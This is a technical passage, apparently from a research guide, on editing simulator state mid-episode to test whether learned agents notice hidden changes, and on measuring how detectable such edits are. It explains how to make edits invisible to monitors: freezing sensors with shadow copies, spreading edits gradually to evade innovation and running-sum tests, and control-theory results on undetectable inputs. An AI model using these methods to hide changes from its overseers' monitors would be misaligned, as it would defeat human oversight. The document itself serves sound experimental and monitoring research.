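Changing a block's weight mid-episode to another value in space A tests whether an agent trained across that range notices the change. If the new weight is in space B, the agent may notice the change but still fail because it never learned to handle such a heavy block.

The benchmark makes edits through intervention actors, small programs that receive all the exposed variables at each time step and may change them. The experimenter sets which episodes an actor is active in, how often it acts and at which step within the episode. Example code in CausalWorld's *Getting Started* also changes the goal repeatedly without resetting the environment.

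The published baselines did not use this ability. They cover four tasks, three learning algorithms, three training schedules and five random seeds, for a total of 180 trained agents. Each task had 12 test protocols of 200 episodes each, and every protocol changed variables only at the start of an episode. The results therefore show how well a skill transfers to a world that is altered from the start, but do not measure whether an agent notices a change partway through.

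In the pushing task, agents trained on a single fixed setup still did well when the block started somewhere else, but did badly with new goal positions. Agents trained with varied goals handled new ones well. Agents trained with everything varied at once rarely learned anything, even after 100 million steps. No agent learned to stack two blocks. An experimenter who wants to study edits should therefore start with a task the agent can do, such as pushing, because an agent that fails even without an edit gives no useful behaviour to compare.

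According to a note in the CausalWorld source, saving and restoring do not work if an intervention happens in between, so an experimenter cannot save once, make the edit, and then go back to run the sham. A seeded reset avoids this problem. The snapshot also omits the counter that ends an episode when time runs out, so a restored branch would stop too early. Controlling the robot by fingertip position is not deterministic, according to the same code, so exact replays require another control mode.

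The edit may also fail. The function that applies it returns a success flag, which the experimenter has to check. CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.wrappers.curriculum_wrappers*, which runs the intervention actors, responds to a failed edit by requesting a new one, up to five times. If the actor chooses at random, the edit that succeeds may differ from the one first proposed. If all the attempts fail, the episode continues anyway. The log should therefore record the variable's value after the edit, not the value the experimenter asked for.

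### Editing games

Atari games are a common test for learning agents, but the standard software for running them, the Arcade Learning Environment, runs each game as a sealed program. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rewrites three Atari games, Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, so that researchers can pause a game at any frame, export its state as readable text, change it and resume. It stores settings that normally stay fixed for a whole game in one structure and everything that may change between frames in another. A mid-episode edit usually changes the second structure.

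Toybox's rewritten games closely resemble the Atari originals but are not exact copies, because the original source code is not public. Tosch and colleagues trained 30 agents per game and found broadly similar scores and rankings in both versions, with some exceptions. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable, because Toybox has only the first level. Researchers can use Toybox to test claims about what agents pay attention to, including claims based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a decision.

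An edit may not last even when the simulator's state is readable. In Amidar, the player paints a maze while enemies patrol it. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the original game that the enemies follow a fixed list of positions. If the experimenter moves an enemy next to the player, it jumps to the next position on the list one frame later. To make such edits meaningful, Tosch and colleagues added other movement rules, including one in which enemies chase the player when they can see them.

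*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the original games and writes directly into the console's memory. It builds on earlier projects that mapped which memory cells hold properties such as an object's position or colour. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. HackAtari offers 50 variations on 16 games this way.

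In Pong, an edit can fail to change the game even though the write succeeds. Cells 21 and 50 both contain the position of the opponent's paddle. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but if the experimenter writes to cell 50, the game overwrites the new value on the next frame without using it. Cell 50 is therefore not part of the state in the sense used here, because it does not determine what happens next. Either cell would contain the new value straight after the write, so the experimenter has to advance the game by a frame before checking whether the edit worked.

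Some HackAtari variations repeat the write at every step. In "Lazy Enemy" Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The program tracks the ball's direction and keeps overwriting the opponent's paddle position while the ball is heading towards the agent. After a single edit, by contrast, the normal dynamics resume. If the diamond's position were repeatedly overwritten to keep it outside the vault, nobody could carry it back in.

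Agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 16.0 in the normal game but −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it, so the variation is not too hard to play. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the drop to agents that had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The agents could see the opponent's new behaviour throughout, so their observations reflected the edit.

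### Freezing a sensor

To hide an edit from the camera, the experimenter needs the images the camera would have taken without the edit. Several methods can produce them, but each fails in some cases.

Repeating the last camera frame is the easiest method, but it fails as soon as anything in view should move, including the agent's own robot arm. If the agent receives the last four frames at once, all four are identical within three steps, and everything that was moving seems to have stopped. The agent can then tell that something is wrong with the camera without knowing anything about the diamond.

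Replaying the pictures from the sham branch gives a natural video in which the guard walks past on time. The video also matches the agent's own movements as long as the agent does exactly what it did in the sham branch, which it will if every sensor is frozen and the agent is deterministic. Once the scale reads "light", however, the agent may respond to the edit by sending the arm to investigate, and the video will then be wrong because it still shows the arm resting.

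A shadow copy, which is a second simulator started from the same save but never edited, solves this problem. At every step, the experimenter gives it the action the agent has just chosen in the edited world, and the agent sees the shadow copy's camera picture. If the agent reaches for the pedestal, the arm in the picture reaches too. The picture is what the camera would have shown if the agent had taken the same actions without the edit.

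The shadow copy stops matching the edited world when the agent touches the diamond. The picture shows the gripper closing around the diamond and lifting it, but in the edited world the gripper closes on nothing. The joint readings therefore show that its fingers have met, while the picture shows them held apart. This disagreement is evidence of the edit, and the ideal-observer baseline should include it. The experimenter could take the joint readings from the shadow copy as well, but that removes evidence the agent would otherwise have.

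In MuJoCo, the shadow can be a second data structure for the same model, with the state copied into it. If the edit changes a mass or a friction coefficient, the shadow needs its own copy of the model, or the change will affect both worlds. CausalWorld attaches each camera to a particular physics simulation and uses a separate simulation for the goal images, so pointing a camera at an unedited world fits its design.

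A variant that needs less computation copies the current edited state into a scratch simulator at every step, puts the diamond back on the pedestal there, runs a forward pass and renders the picture. The arm and the guard always appear where they really are, and nothing needs to be simulated twice. But the diamond in the picture cannot respond to anything, so if the arm sweeps across the pedestal, it passes straight through the diamond. This variant is good enough when the agent has no way to reach the diamond.

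The same method can also make the picture show an empty pedestal while the diamond is still there. The experimenter removes the diamond only in the scratch copy. Resani and Shi use a related construction, called a context twin. They keep the state and action the same and change only something that affects how the scene looks, such as a pattern in the border of the image.

A frozen camera needs its own sham test. The experimenter turns on the freezing procedure in a branch with no real edit and compares each frozen picture with the live one. With a shadow copy, the two should match pixel for pixel. Any difference could let the agent or a probe detect that the freeze is on.

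### Faults and their symptoms

Overlapping bodies are a common fault after a write. If the experimenter places the diamond slightly inside the shelf, the physics engine treats the overlap as a violent collision and pushes the two apart, sometimes fast enough to knock over other objects. An agent could then detect the edit through any sensor that picks up the impact, and a model that predicts the next observation would make a large prediction error. The experimenter can check the contact list after the forward pass and choose another position if bodies overlap. MuJoCo can also log the total energy, which tends to rise when a simulation becomes unstable. In extreme cases the engine detects invalid or very large numbers and automatically resets the simulation, which would put the diamond back on its pedestal.

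Random numbers can cause subtler trouble even if the experimenter restores the generator correctly. Suppose that while the diamond is present, the simulator draws a random number at each step to decide whether the robber goes for it. Removing the diamond eliminates that draw. The guard, whose route depends on the same sequence, then gets different numbers and takes another path. The camera's shadow copy still follows the old sequence, so its guard no longer matches the real one. Giving each random process its own generator prevents this. Drawing all the random events before the episode starts also works, as Deb and Krishnan do in their supply-chain simulation.

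An agent can detect the edit through its reward, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a sensor. In CausalWorld, the default reward is the fraction of the goal shape that the blocks fill, computed from their true positions. If the experimenter removes a block from the goal while the camera image is frozen, the reward still drops. This does not matter for a trained agent that never receives its reward. But some agents take the last reward as an input, and an agent that is still learning will change its behaviour in response to it. For both kinds of agent, the experimenter should either take the reward from the shadow copy or treat it as another sensor and include it in the baseline.

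CausalWorld's code for intervention actors advances the simulation, computes the reward and then applies the edit, so the agent receives a reward from before the edit with an observation from after it. The reward doesn't reflect the edit until the next step. The agent can also detect the edit from other signals, such as the episode ending automatically when the diamond leaves the vault, or a list of readings getting shorter when an object disappears. CausalWorld can return the true values of the state variables alongside each observation, which is useful for the experimenter's log as long as no part of the agent's code reads them.

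| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Objects fly apart or the total energy jumps right after the edit | The edited body overlaps another one |
| The camera or the scale reports the old state for one step | No forward pass after the write, so contacts and sensor values are stale |
| The sham branch slowly drifts away from the untouched one | The save left out the warm start, contact data or another hidden component |
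| The guard takes a different route although nobody edited him | The random-number sequence changed |
| The agent reacts even though every sensor is frozen | The reward, the end-of-episode signal or the extra data reveal the edit |
| The variable returns to its old course after one frame | The program computes it from another variable, which the edit did not change |
| Bodies hang still after a change in gravity | The engine has put them to sleep |
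| The clock returns to zero | The engine reset the simulation after finding invalid numbers |
| The log lists an edit but the true state never changed | The simulator rejected the edit |

Comparing the complete true state of the edited and sham branches one step after the edit reveals many of these faults. Only the diamond and whatever was touching it should differ. If the guard's position already differs, the agent's behaviour cannot be the reason, because the agent has had no time to influence him.

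## Detecting an unrealistic edit from the dynamics

An edit can pass all of those checks and still look impossible. If the diamond vanishes in plain view, the simulator has applied the edit correctly, but no diamond ever disappeared between two frames in training. Suppose the agent then stops its patrol. It may have registered the loss of the diamond, or it may stop whenever the picture changes in an unfamiliar way, in which case it would also have stopped if a potted plant had vanished. Its behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, so the experimenter should measure how strange the edit is before testing the agent.

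A strange edit can still be useful if the experimenter pairs it with an equally strange one that doesn't matter to the task, such as removing the plant. An agent that reacts to the diamond edit but ignores the plant edit is responding to more than strangeness. Matching the two edits requires a numerical measure of their strangeness.

### Surprise as prediction error

The usual number is surprise, the size of the gap between what a dynamics model predicted and what the sensors then delivered. The experimenter gets it as follows:

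1. Record unedited episodes and set some aside for calibration.
2. Train a dynamics model on the others. It takes the observations so far and the latest action, and predicts the next observation, ô.
3. At every step, compute the surprise S = ‖o − ô‖², the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted observation.
4. Compute S on the calibration episodes and choose a threshold that few of them exceed, say 1%.
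5. Compute S on the edited and sham branches and count how many of each exceed the threshold.

The calibration episodes have to be separate from the training data because a model's errors are usually smaller on data it was trained on than on new data. Setting the threshold on the highest surprise in each episode is also safer than setting it on individual steps. If episodes last 200 steps, a threshold that 1% of ordinary steps exceed produces two false alarms per episode on average.

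Raw pixels contain unpredictable detail, such as flicker and film grain, so many models instead predict an embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the picture. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together, so that the embedding of the next picture is easy to predict from the current embedding and the action. Each embedding has 192 numbers, and surprise is the gap between the predicted and actual embedding. This score can only detect changes that the encoder preserves. In the worst case, called collapse, the encoder gives every picture the same embedding, so predictions are perfect and no edit causes any surprise. *LeWorldModel* prevents this with an extra training term that keeps the embeddings spread out.

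A single threshold classifies each episode as edited or unedited. To summarise performance over all thresholds, researchers plot the ROC curve, which shows the share of edited episodes that the test flags against the share of unedited episodes that it flags by mistake. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen edited episode has higher surprise than a randomly chosen unedited one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three unedited episodes have surprise scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three edited ones have scores of 3, 5 and 6. The edited episode has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

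An experimenter who wants an edit to look natural hopes for an AUROC of about 0.5, whereas someone building an alarm wants one near 1. A useless dynamics model would also produce about 0.5, so the experimenter needs a positive control, such as an edit that moves the diamond across the room between two frames. If the model doesn't flag that edit, its failure to flag subtler ones isn't evidence that they look natural.

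The simulator can make the predictions itself, since the sham branch shows exactly what would have happened without the edit. But comparing the two branches measures how much the edit changed, not how implausible the change was. If the robber might have turned left or right, an edit that sends him the other way changes the picture a great deal without making it unnatural. In a simulator with random events, it is fairer to compare the edited branch with the spread of many sham branches run with different random numbers. A learned model is still useful as a rough stand-in for what an agent could have learned from the same episodes.

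### The normalised innovation test

For simple dynamics, the threshold can come from theory. A Kalman filter is the form that the Bayesian filter takes when the dynamics are linear and all the noise is Gaussian. At each step it predicts the next sensor reading, ŷ, and the variance of that prediction, V, which combines uncertainty about the state with sensor noise. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction, ν = y − ŷ, is the innovation. The test uses the normalised innovation squared:

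q = ν² / V

With several sensors, the test statistic q is νᵀV⁻¹ν, where ν is the vector of prediction errors and V is its covariance matrix. Dividing by V accounts for the precision of the prediction. An error of 5 cm is alarming if the prediction should be accurate to within 1 cm, but unremarkable if it should be accurate to within 10 cm. If the filter's model is correct, q follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per reading. With one reading, q averages 1 and exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time.

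Say the robot arm is sliding the diamond along a rail and the filter predicts it will be at 50 cm. The predicted position has a variance of 3 cm² and the camera's measurement adds 1 cm², so V is 4 cm² and the standard deviation is 2 cm. In an unedited step the camera measures 51 cm, so q = 1²/4 = 0.25. If the experimenter moves the diamond 8 cm along the rail and the camera measures 58 cm, q = 8²/4 = 16, far above the threshold. If the experimenter moves it only 3 cm and the camera measures 53 cm, q = 3²/4 = 2.25 and the edit passes as ordinary noise. Allowing for noise in the readings, the test detects about 92% of the 8 cm jumps and 14% of the 3 cm ones.

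The alarm lasts only one step, because with these variances the filter moves its estimate three quarters of the way towards each new reading. One step after the 8 cm jump, the expected innovation is down to 2 cm, which is normal. A monitor that starts a step late will probably miss the edit.

Values of q that are too low are also suspicious. If a camera is stuck on one image while the diamond lies still, its measurements lose their usual noise and q stays near zero for many steps. A test that flags only large errors would miss this because the predictions appear very accurate.

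### Energy and momentum

The experimenter can also check the true state against conservation laws. Total mechanical energy should change only by the work that motors and outside forces do, minus what friction turns into heat. If the experimenter moves a diamond weighing 0.1 kg to a shelf 1.5 m higher, the diamond gains 0.1 × 9.8 × 1.5 ≈ 1.5 joules that no motor supplied. Simulators calculate in finite time steps and don't conserve energy exactly, so the experimenter should also use unedited episodes to set the tolerance for this check.

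Editing a physical parameter can break a conservation law even if no object suddenly changes position or velocity. Suppose the diamond is sliding at 0.4 m/s when the experimenter doubles its mass. Its momentum doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 kg·m/s with no force to explain the change. Halving the speed restores the momentum, but then the kinetic energy falls from 0.008 to 0.004 joules. No speed preserves both, so it is better to change the mass while the diamond is at rest.

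These checks can disagree with surprise in either direction. Moving a resting diamond one metre along a level shelf changes neither energy nor momentum, yet anyone watching would notice. Lifting it while the camera is frozen violates conservation of energy, but the agent sees nothing odd. Surprise matters more when testing whether the agent is reacting to strangeness, because it is computed from what the agent receives.

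### Teleports and colour changes

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks, with edits much like those in the vault. Push-T is the block-pushing task that Resani and Shi also used. In TwoRoom, a dot travels through a door between two rooms. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and places it at a target. Each test had an unedited episode, one in which an object abruptly changed colour midway, and one in which objects jumped to random positions. Depending on the task, these were the dot, the cube, or both the block and the agent pushing it.

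Teleporting raised surprise significantly in all three tasks (p < 0.01 in a paired test). Colour changes caused a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. Maes and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. The model may still detect colour changes, since a small sample or noisy scores can also produce a non-significant result.

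In *Two Actions from One State*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test and got a less favourable result for LeWorldModel. Their model, Fork-JEPA, has the same architecture but some extra training data. They restore a saved simulator state, run two different actions from it, and train the model to predict the difference between the outcomes. They also train it to reconstruct the previous embedding from the next one. For the surprise test, they used 100 matched events per task. The normal, recoloured and teleported versions of each event had the same starting context and actions. The table gives the average prediction errors.

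| Task | Model | Normal | Colour change | Teleport | Teleport ÷ colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 0.0686 | 1.5533 | 2.0644 | 1.3 |
| TwoRoom | Fork-JEPA | 0.0072 | 0.4280 | 3.1959 | 7.5 |
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | 0.0096 | 0.7724 | 1.9399 | 2.5 |
| Push-T | Fork-JEPA | 0.0086 | 0.5817 | 1.9985 | 3.4 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 0.0043 | 0.5981 | 1.1242 | 1.9 |
| Cube | Fork-JEPA | 0.0029 | 0.2887 | 0.8693 | 3.0 |

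Each model has its own error scale, so errors can only be compared within a row. Fork-JEPA separates teleports from colour changes more sharply in every task, and the gap is widest in TwoRoom. Wu and colleagues link this to how well each model predicts the effects of actions, which they also measured. This ability also matters for probes.

The TwoRoom result for LeWorldModel is hard to reconcile with the original report. Recolouring the dot raised the model's average error to 23 times the normal level, close to the 30 times for teleporting it. The two groups did not run identical tests. In Push-T, for example, Wu and colleagues recoloured the goal region, whereas Maes and colleagues recoloured the block, but that does not explain the TwoRoom result. An experimenter who plans to use colour changes as a harmless comparison should first measure how much surprise they cause with the model and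 task at hand.

A ratio of 7.5 in the last column means that the model reacts much more to impossible motion than to an impossible change of colour. But even the colour changes raised Fork-JEPA's error to between 59 and 100 times its normal level, so they would stand out too. To judge whether an edit looks natural, an experimenter should therefore compare it with unedited episodes instead of relying on this ratio. AUROC can't be calculated from the averages either, because it depends on how much the scores vary from event to event.

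### Changing one variable at a time

A teleport in Push-T changes every relevant part of the state at once. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) used a corruption closer to a single edit. In a real transition, it replaced one variable of the true next state with that variable's value from a different transition, chosen to make the jump large and implausible. A small linear model then scored clean and corrupted transitions by its prediction error.

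They studied how the embedding organises its information. An ordinary embedding may contain an object's position and colour but spread both over all its numbers. DSReg rotates the embedding so that, as far as possible, each number corresponds to one variable of the world. The monitor learned from only 64 transitions and could use just two inputs to predict each output. If every number in the embedding mixes many variables, two inputs are too few, and the monitor makes large and variable errors even on clean transitions. A rotation preserves distances, so the corruption is equally large before and after it, but the clean errors are smaller afterwards, which makes the corruption easier to detect.

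With encoders trained on images, the AUROC rose from 0.995 to 0.999. In these tests, Zheng and colleagues rendered the corrupted state as an image and encoded it again, so the change reached the monitor only through the encoder. Both scores are close to perfect because the jumps were deliberately large, so they provide little evidence of how well the monitor would detect subtle edits.

### Impossible videos

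This way of testing models comes from research on infants. Psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measure how long the baby looks at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to V-JEPA, a Meta video model trained to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of videos. The model receives some frames and predicts the embeddings of the following ones. The sum of the absolute prediction errors is its surprise score. In a matched pair of videos, the one with the higher score counts as the model's choice of the impossible one.

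V-JEPA picked correctly in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a benchmark of simple simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more physical properties, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. Guessing gives 50%. In a breakdown by property, a smaller version of the model did well at detecting that objects had vanished, but was no better than untrained networks at detecting objects that passed through each other or failed to react to a collision. A monitor like this might therefore flag a missing diamond but not one that has sunk halfway into its shelf.

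Garrido and colleagues also found that a video's average surprise works better for comparing matched pairs, because everything except the violation cancels out, while its maximum surprise works better for judging single videos. In their test of objects vanishing or appearing from nowhere, single impossible videos scored about 1.5 standard deviations above possible ones by the maximum, but only about 0.6 by the average. The average can therefore be used to compare an edited branch with its sham, and the maximum suits a monitor that sees only one episode.

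Success on IntPhys did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, in which something temporarily blocks the view or the camera turns away. It groups the videos in fours so that the same motion is possible in one scene and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight along an empty path, but the same motion is impossible if a brick wall stands across the path. This prevents a model from succeeding just because some motions are harder to predict.

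| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

Bordes and colleagues report no human score on IntPhys, but Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did at least as well as people on its private test set. Gemini answered questions about the videos, while the other three models were evaluated using surprise scores. The model figures are the best from several settings, so they somewhat overstate the models' performance. They date from 2025, and much stronger general-purpose models have appeared since.

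Research from 2026 on video models has mostly used probes trained to tell possible events from impossible ones. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of roughly 55% to 68% for every model it tested on IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78.4% for V-JEPA 2 with a probe that can attend to different moments in the video, but 41.2% with a linear probe. That paper's percentages are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test set of only 51 items and an uncertainty of several points either way.

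The prediction error may not reflect a violation even when a probe can read it from the embedding. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) treats these as separate questions. It finds that linear probes on a large V-JEPA 2 model distinguish possible from impossible events only 58% of the time, but correctly identify which of four visual styles a clip uses 98% of the time.

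Surprise scores depend heavily on the setup. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all 2,048 GRASP pairs and reported 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, against 57.8% for a version further trained on physical measurements. Garrido and colleagues had reported 66% for the original after choosing the best number of context frames for each property. They also found that fixing this number lowered V-JEPA's score only slightly, so the choice of setting may not fully explain the gap between 50.7% and 66%. An experimenter should fix such settings on calibration data before scoring the edits under study.

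### Where prediction error misleads

A dynamics model that predicts badly will miss edits, because the error an edit adds is hard to distinguish from the model's usual error. Maes and colleagues ran their test on two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM. Both flagged teleports and colour changes in the two simpler tasks, but neither reliably flagged either change in OGBench-Cube. Yet DINO-WM was slightly better than LeWorldModel at planning how to move the cube, so a model that is good enough to control a robot may still be poor at detecting edits. The choice of layer also matters. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that embeddings from the middle of V-JEPA 2's encoder give better results on the IntPhys surprise task than those from its last layers.

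The experimenter can extend the positive control to measure this weakness by moving the diamond 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cm in different branches and recording how often the monitor flags each jump. If the monitor flags nothing below 8 cm, a low score for a 3 cm edit is only weak evidence that the edit looks natural.

False alarms come from events that are natural but hard to predict. Garrido and colleagues found that surprise jumped whenever a new object entered the scene. They reduced these jumps by making each prediction with several amounts of context and keeping the lowest error. In the vault, the guard's arrival could cause such a jump, and a real theft certainly could if thefts are rare in training. Raising the threshold enough to avoid flagging these events would also let many edits through.

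The experimenter can score edited episodes against episodes in which a robber really takes the diamond, rather than against all ordinary ones. If the edit causes about as much surprise as a real theft, an agent's reaction to it is harder to dismiss as a reaction to strangeness. If it causes ten times as much, the experimenter should change the edit, for instance by opening the door first. The calibration set needs enough thefts to show how much surprise a theft normally causes, and three would be too few.

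A monitor that averages its error over the whole frame can miss a small edit. V-JEPA divides each frame into 196 patches. If the diamond covers two of them and the error there rises tenfold, the average error over the frame rises by only about 9%, assuming the patches started with equal errors. *PhysForce* (2026), which addresses a related problem in training video generators, restricts V-JEPA's error to regions where something relevant is changing, so that a static background doesn't dominate the score. An experimenter knows where the edit happened and can score those patches separately. This test is stricter than averaging, and it is sensible because an agent trained to guard the diamond may pay particular attention to that part of the frame.

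Scoring small regions also makes irrelevant variation more noticeable. IntPhys 2 includes 60 videos for measuring this, with the same events rendered three times with slightly different clouds or wind. Ideally, a model's surprise should be nearly the same for all three. In the vault, sham branches with different random numbers serve the same purpose.

Gradual edits are harder to detect. Suppose the experimenter moves the diamond an extra 30 cm along its rail over 20 steps, or 1.5 cm per step. The Kalman filter keeps correcting its estimate, so the average innovation settles at 2 cm, which is only one standard deviation. The test then raises an alarm on about 6% of steps instead of the usual 1%. But the innovations tend to point the same way. Over the 20 steps they add up to about 39 cm on average, whereas in unedited episodes the sum varies around zero with a standard deviation of 9 cm, so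 a monitor that keeps a running sum would usually detect the edit.

Even the running sum can't reliably detect the same 30 cm if it is spread over 400 steps. The innovations still add up to about 40 cm, but accumulated random noise now gives the sum a standard deviation of 40 cm in unedited episodes. How gradual an edit must be before no monitor could detect it is a separate theoretical question.

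### Edits behind a frozen sensor

None of these experiments froze a sensor. In the tests of LeWorldModel and Fork-JEPA, the camera showed the teleported object in its new place, and Zheng and colleagues rendered each corrupted state before scoring it. Their results therefore concern edits that appear in the sensor readings, and do not measure how well surprise detects a disagreement between the simulator's true state and what the camera shows.

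The closest evidence comes from videos in which something blocks the view. Garrido and colleagues found that both V-JEPA and people did worse when the violation happened behind an obstacle. In Bordes and colleagues' benchmark, where the view is always blocked at some point, the models performed close to chance. But in these videos the view clears again and the impossible outcome becomes visible, which never happens with a frozen camera.

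If every sensor is frozen and the pictures come from an exact shadow copy, the observations are identical to those the same actions would have produced without the edit. The surprise scores are therefore identical too, and the AUROC is 0.5 however good the model is. This makes the AUROC a test of the freezing procedure, since a value clearly above 0.5 means that the procedure has left a trace in the observations, such as a slight difference in how the shadow copy renders the scene.

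When the camera is frozen but the scale still works, the scale's readings can raise surprise, but a threshold on single steps may not be enough to detect the edit. The scale in the vault wrongly reads "light" on 5% of ordinary steps, so a threshold that only 1% of ordinary steps exceed cannot flag one light reading. But with the diamond in place, the chance that the next five readings are all light is about one in three million. The monitor therefore has to combine evidence over several steps, and its dynamics model has to predict the two sensors jointly. A model that predicts the scale only from the scale's past readings would soon predict more light readings and would never detect that they conflict with the camera image.

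Even then, high surprise would not prove the edit unrealistic, because a real theft with a broken camera would also produce a run of light readings while the picture showed a diamond. The fair comparison is with unedited episodes that include both a theft and a camera failure. An experimenter who has included some camera failures in training can set a few aside for this comparison.

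## Edits that no monitor can detect, and how to design realistic ones

If every sensor reads from an exact shadow copy of the unedited simulation, no monitor can detect an edit, because the readings are the same with and without it. Some edits are undetectable even when every sensor works normally. Control engineers have worked out which ones, because they need to know which faults and intrusions in a power grid or water network no monitor could detect. Their mathematics also shows what an experimenter gives up by making an edit undetectable.

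### Three kinds of monitor

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the plant as a linear system with unknown inputs. In discrete time steps, and without the known control signals, a simple version is:

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + D uₖ

Here x is the list of state variables, y the list of sensor readings and u the unknown input. The matrix A advances the state by one step, and C determines what the sensors measure. B feeds the unknown input into the state, and D adds it directly to the readings. Moving the diamond is an input through B, and altering the camera's output is an input through D. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an omniscient adversary, who knows A, C and the full state at all times. An experimenter who can read the simulator's memory has much the same knowledge.

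They distinguish three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks the readings at each moment separately, so it can notice that two scales under the same pedestal disagree. A dynamic monitor also uses A and checks whether the whole record is consistent. An active monitor is a dynamic monitor that adds a test signal to the system and checks whether the readings respond to it.

A static monitor cannot detect any change made only to the state. If the diamond jumps half a metre between two pictures, each picture shows it in an ordinary place, and only comparing the two reveals the jump.

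### When a change is undetectable

Let y(x₀, u) be the record of readings produced by starting state x₀ and unknown input u. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a dynamic monitor cannot detect u exactly when

y(x₁, u) = y(x₂, 0)

at every time, for some starting states x₁ and x₂. The right-hand side is an ordinary run with no disturbance, possibly from a different start. The monitor has only the readings to go on, so it must give both runs the same verdict. If it raised an alarm for the first, it would raise a false alarm for the second.

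Because the system is linear, one run can be subtracted from the other. What remains is a run that starts at x₁ − x₂, receives the input u and produces readings of zero throughout. Engineers call this kind of hidden motion the zero dynamics. It exists exactly when some number s, some nonzero state x and some input g satisfy

(sI − A)x − Bg = 0 and Cx + Dg = 0

The first equation means that the input g multiplies the state x by s in one step, and the second that the sensors read zero meanwhile. Such an s is called an invariant zero. In discrete time, the hidden motion dies out if |s| is less than 1 and grows if |s| is greater than 1.

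Which motions stay hidden depends on the sensors. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (Shaaban, Fourati et al., 2024) uses a simple car model with two state variables, sideways velocity and rate of turning. If the only sensor measures turning, the car can slide sideways without affecting the reading, though the slide dies out. If the only sensor measures sideways acceleration, the hidden motion can grow, depending on the car's tyres and weight distribution. With both sensors, no motion can stay hidden, because the two readings determine both state variables.

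### A single jump

Most edits in the vault are single jumps. The experimenter adds a vector d to the state at one time step, and then the normal dynamics resume. After k steps the jump has changed the state by Aᵏd, and therefore the readings by

C Aᵏ d

The jump is invisible if this is zero for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With n state variables, checking the first n values is enough, because if those are all zero, the later ones are too.

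Suppose the diamond slides along a frictionless rail, and the state consists of its position in metres and its velocity in metres per second. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, each step adds 0.1 times the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged, so A has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1). The table shows how much each jump changes the reading.

| Jump | Sensor | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
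|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity +0.5 | Position | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Position +0.5 | Position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Velocity +0.5 | Velocity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position +0.5 | Velocity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A velocity jump does not affect the first position reading, but it shifts each later one by 0.05 m more than the one before. With a noisy sensor, the monitor may need several steps to detect the jump. If the only sensor measures velocity, the monitor can never detect a position jump, because the diamond moves the same way wherever it is on the rail.

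The monitor must also have been running before the jump. If it starts afterwards, the edited state is another possible starting state, so the monitor can't detect any jump. Without noise, n readings from before the jump are enough to predict all the later ones, so the monitor can detect any jump that changes a later reading.

Knowledge of the starting state can partly replace earlier readings. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, give the example of a remotely controlled vehicle that must have started with zero velocity because it was not yet running. They also tested two detectors on a simulated aircraft with false inputs chosen to excite its zero dynamics. The detector given the aircraft's initial horizontal velocity raised an alarm at time step 3, while the one given no information about the starting state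 never did. But even a detector given the whole starting state cannot detect a change that leaves every reading exactly as it would have been.

### Cancelling a visible jump

A frozen sensor hides a jump that would otherwise be visible by subtracting C Aᵏ d from the reading at every step. For the velocity jump on the rail, the position sensor would report 0.05 m less than the true position after one step, 0.10 m less after two, and so on. A shadow copy does the same without a formula, because it supplies the readings of the unedited state.

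A second sensor that still works can restore detection. If a velocity sensor stays live while the position sensor is frozen, it shows the extra 0.5 m/s immediately. But the second sensor has to respond to the specific edit being made, so a live velocity sensor doesn't help detect a position jump.

One trustworthy sensor can be enough to detect false measurements in a large system. In a standard model of a 14-node power grid, as few as four false measurements can escape a static monitor. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a dynamic monitor detects any number of them if it has exact readings of one generator's rotor angle over time, because those readings are enough to reconstruct the whole state. The scale under the pedestal plays a similar role for the diamond.

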